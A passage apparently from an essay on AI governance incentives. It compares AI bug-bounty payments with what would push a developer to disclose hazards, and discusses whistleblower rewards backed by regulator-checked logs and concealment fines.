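The payments also go in the opposite direction from the ones a regulator would need to make, because the developer pays outsiders for information about its own model. If the outsiders sign a confidentiality agreement, the developer may end up knowing even more that the public doesn't. The amounts are a poor guide to what would persuade a company to disclose a hazard itself. Anthropic's maximum payment of $35,000 may be worth a researcher's time, but it is 0.35% of the $10 million that an H developer loses in the running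 example.

The essay also mentions a proposal to offer large rewards to people who expose major AI risks that a company is keeping private. These rewards could go to employees, who know what the logs contain and would be motivated by a much smaller sum. A regulator could check an employee's report by asking for the relevant log. If the fine for concealment were 100, honesty would be worthwhile for the company as long as the reward brought an employee forward in at least one case in ten.
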